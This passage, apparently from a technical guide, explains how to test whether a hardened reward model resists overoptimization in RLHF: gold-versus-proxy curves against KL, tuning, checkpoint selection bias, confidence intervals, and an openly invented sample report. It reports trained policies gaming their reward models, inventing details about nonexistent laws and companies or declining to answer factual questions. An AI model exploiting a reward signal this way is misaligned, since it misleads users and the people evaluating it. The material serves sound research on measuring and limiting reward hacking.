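Its average gold reward is the initial policy's average of $Gw$. Since $w$ averages 1, the gain over the initial policy is $\mathbb{E}[Gw] - \mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, or

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}(G, w)$$

A team can compute this for both reward models at many values of $\beta$ and get two idealized curves before any training. In the paper's tests, which used the same reward for training and measurement, the estimate usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. Estimates for weak penalties needed more responses, because a few high-scoring ones then dominate the average.

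Real training may fall far short of these curves. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest possible proxy reward at each KL. PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt, stayed well below it, even though the plots show the best run from an extensive hyperparameter search. If a hardened model wins under best-of-n but not under reinforcement learning, the cause may be the training.

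A team still needs reinforcement learning when best-of-n shows no difference, because hardening may have repaired exploits that the initial policy almost never writes.

### Training until gold reward has clearly fallen

Both runs should continue well past their peaks. One workable rule is to stop once gold reward has stayed at least 0.1 standard deviations below its highest value for five evaluations in a row. At each checkpoint the team should save the weights and record:

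- the number of steps and the compute used so far
- KL per response, KL per token and the average response length
- proxy reward and gold reward

Frequent evaluation doesn't have to require much extra generation. Wang and colleagues trained for 600 steps and had the policy answer 500 held-out prompts every 10 steps. This added 30,000 responses, about a tenth of the number generated for training.

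Their runs also show why the log should include response length. With one combination of policy and reward model, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. At a constant KL per token, that growth alone would nearly quadruple the KL per response.

The penalty also has to be weak enough for gold reward to fall. In one run with a coefficient of 0.005, gold reward peaked at step 370, then stayed flat until step 600 while proxy reward kept rising. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, gold reward ended at most 0.007 standard deviations below its peak. In an exploratory run at 0.001, it ended 0.067 standard deviations below. A team that wants a complete sweep should therefore start with a very weak penalty or none.

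### Tuning each reward model separately

Settings chosen for the ordinary reward model bias the comparison in its favor. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes the same problem with training algorithms. It tested an alternative to PPO with default settings that others had tuned for PPO, and suggests that the alternative might improve significantly with its own tuning.

Wang and colleagues trained policies against the lower of two reward-model scores, one from each of two model families, using the same training settings as for their single reward model. Judges preferred the resulting policies to the initial one 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for policies trained against the single model. The ensemble may be worse, or it may have needed a different learning rate or penalty. Final win rates from one set of training settings can't separate these explanations.

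A fair search uses the same number of settings for each reward model. For example, combining three learning rates with three penalties takes 18 runs for two reward models. Each run continues past its peak, because the setting that looks best early may not reach the highest gold reward. The runs with 1-billion-parameter policies in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* each took about 5 hours on four A100 chips, so 18 such runs would take about 360 A100-hours.

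After choosing a setting for each model on the selection prompts, the team should train again with new random seeds and report only the new runs, because the best of nine settings probably scored highest partly by luck.

### Checkpoints or endpoints

A team can plot gold reward against KL using the checkpoints of one run or the final checkpoints of separate runs trained with different KL penalties.

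Checkpoints take much less compute, since a single run gives the whole curve. Endpoints are closer to what a developer would deploy after training with a penalty, but each point requires a full run and is subject to random variation between runs. The uneven penalty sweep in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows how large that variation can be. Its scores are proxy rewards, which should rise steadily as the penalty weakens, so the dips must come from noise or unfinished training rather than overoptimization. A team can use dips in its own proxy scores as a warning that the gold scores from the same runs are probably noisy too.

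Fitting a smooth curve through endpoints hides this noise without removing it. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) fits a quadratic to the endpoints of each method and marks the peak of the fitted curve for its own method. The height of a fitted peak depends partly on the formula used. The horizontal positions are also hard to compare. The paper's method penalizes divergence from both the initial policy and the current one, and its points are plotted against a mixture of the two KLs, so a point further to the left is not necessarily closer to the initial policy.

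For most teams, the best plan is to trace the curve with checkpoints from runs with little or no penalty, then add endpoints at two or three penalty strengths, each with several seeds. If the endpoints fall on the checkpoint curve, as they did for Gao and colleagues, the penalty only stops the run early. If they lie above it, the search for the peak has to include them, and both reward models need the same number of runs.

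### Estimating the peak without flattering it

The highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured gold reward has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87, so the highest measurement exceeds the true peak by about 0.09 on average.

This error can also make a slower run appear to have a higher peak. If the ordinary run passes its peak quickly, it may have only 5 checkpoints near the top, so its peak is overstated by about 0.06. A hardened run at a quarter of the speed would have 20 checkpoints there, and its peak would be overstated by 0.09. The hardened model then appears better by about 0.035, although the true peaks are equal.

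Wang and colleagues measure the peak on a smoothed curve to limit this effect. But smoothing lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones. For example, if a run has gold reward $1 - ((t - t_0)/400)^2$ and a checkpoint every 50 steps, averaging five neighboring checkpoints lowers its peak by 0.031. The same averaging lowers the peak of a run three times as slow by only 0.003, so smoothing also favors the slower run.

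The safer method is to pick the checkpoint using the selection prompts, with smoothing if that helps, and then score only that checkpoint on fresh responses to the scoring prompts. This gives an unbiased estimate of the checkpoint's gold reward, because luck in the selection no longer raises the score. The estimate may be slightly below the true peak if the team picked a neighboring checkpoint.

Choosing n for best-of-n on the same prompts used to measure its gold reward also biases the result upward. Aouad and colleagues did this with 128 prompts. The bias is probably small, because neighboring values of n share most of their winning responses. A team could remove it by choosing n on half the prompts, measuring gold reward on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

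Scoring both policies on the same prompts reduces the noise in the comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* scores 2 responses to each of 512 prompts, which is a reasonable size. Suppose gold scores have a variance of 1, and half of it comes from differences in prompt difficulty that affect both policies equally. At that size, the difference between the policies' mean scores has a standard error of 0.054 if they answer different prompts and 0.031 if they answer the same ones.

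With several seeds, the team should find each run's peak, average the peaks for each model, and report an interval for the difference between the two averages. With three seeds per model and similar variation in both groups, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs, gives intervals that are too narrow with so few seeds. For three runs, the bootstrap standard error is about 18% smaller than the one from the usual formula, before any correction for the small sample.

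### What to report

A report should give the peak height with its interval, the peak's location in both KL and steps, and the gold reward at one budget that the team chose in advance. The reward at that budget shows what a developer who can't measure gold reward might get from an ordinary training schedule. If the budget is in KL and falls between two checkpoints, the team can interpolate in distance d, as Wang and colleagues did at 4 nats.

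The peak's location is best given as a range, because curves are flat near their peaks. The made-up ordinary curve from the worked examples peaks at 20 nats, but its gold reward stays within 0.05 of the maximum from about 12 to 31 nats.

Some runs never decline, and what a team can claim then depends on the rest of the data:

- If the hardened run rises clearly above the peak of a complete ordinary sweep, hardening raised the peak, and the measured gain is a minimum.
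- If the hardened run is still rising below the ordinary peak, the team can't yet say which peak is higher.
- If gold reward is flat while KL and proxy reward still rise, the team can report no decline up to the largest KL it reached.
- If gold reward, proxy reward and KL are all flat, the run has stopped moving, and its steady gold reward is no evidence of robustness.
- If the ordinary run never declines either, the test can't show that hardening prevents a decline.

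The team should also read some responses from both peaks, since policies with similar gold rewards can have very different faults. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, policies trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the other reward model left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before training. The main evaluation prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so the gold curves were a poor test for invented details.

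| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened model leads late in training, but the curves coincide against KL | A slower run | Compare peak heights and the growth of d per step |
| The peaks are equally high but at different KLs | Longer responses, or drift that doesn't affect quality | Compare response length and KL per token |
| Gold reward, proxy reward and KL are all flat | The penalty has stopped the run | Weaken the penalty and continue |
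| Gold reward is flat while proxy reward and KL rise | A real plateau, or a fault that the gold model shares | Use a second judge and read the responses |
| The hardened model wins under best-of-n only | Poor training settings, or exploits that only training finds | Retune, then read late responses |
| The hardened model wins under reinforcement learning only | Repaired exploits that the initial policy rarely writes, or better settings | Train each model with the other's settings |
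| The lead disappears on new prompts | A lucky choice of checkpoint | Report only the scoring set |
| The average curve peaks lower than the single runs | Runs that peak at different steps | Average the runs' own peaks |
| Proxy reward dips as the penalty weakens | Noise or unfinished training | Add seeds and train longer |

### A sample report

Every number in this example is invented. Gold rewards are in standard deviations above the initial policy's average, and brackets give 95% intervals.

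We compared an ordinary reward model with one hardened by two rounds of adversarial training. The gold score is the average of the scores from two models that we did not use for hardening. We tried nine settings per reward model on 500 selection prompts, and both did best with the same learning rate and no KL penalty. We then trained three new seeds for each and scored the chosen checkpoints on 1,000 other prompts.

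| | Ordinary | Hardened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n peak, n up to 8,192 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 [−0.01, 0.07] |
| Reinforcement learning peak, by seed | 1.18, 1.21, 1.24 | 1.22, 1.27, 1.30 | |
| Reinforcement learning peak, average | 1.21 | 1.26 | +0.05 [−0.03, 0.13] |
| KL within 0.05 of the peak | 18–30 nats | 35–60 nats | |
| Steps within 0.05 of the peak | 240–310 | 640–840 | |
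| Response length at the peak | 310 tokens | 240 tokens | |
| Gold reward at step 600 | 0.74 | 1.20 | +0.46 [0.35, 0.57] |
| Gold reward at the end of the run | 0.52 (step 800) | 0.88 (step 2,000) | |
| A100-hours up to the peak, with hardening | 90 | 630 | |

*Claim.* Under the same recipe, gold reward took more than twice as many steps to start declining with the hardened model. The policy moved about half as far in d per step, and gold reward peaked at a higher KL. We found no clear difference in peak gold reward. The interval runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.13, so a small improvement in the best reachable policy is possible.
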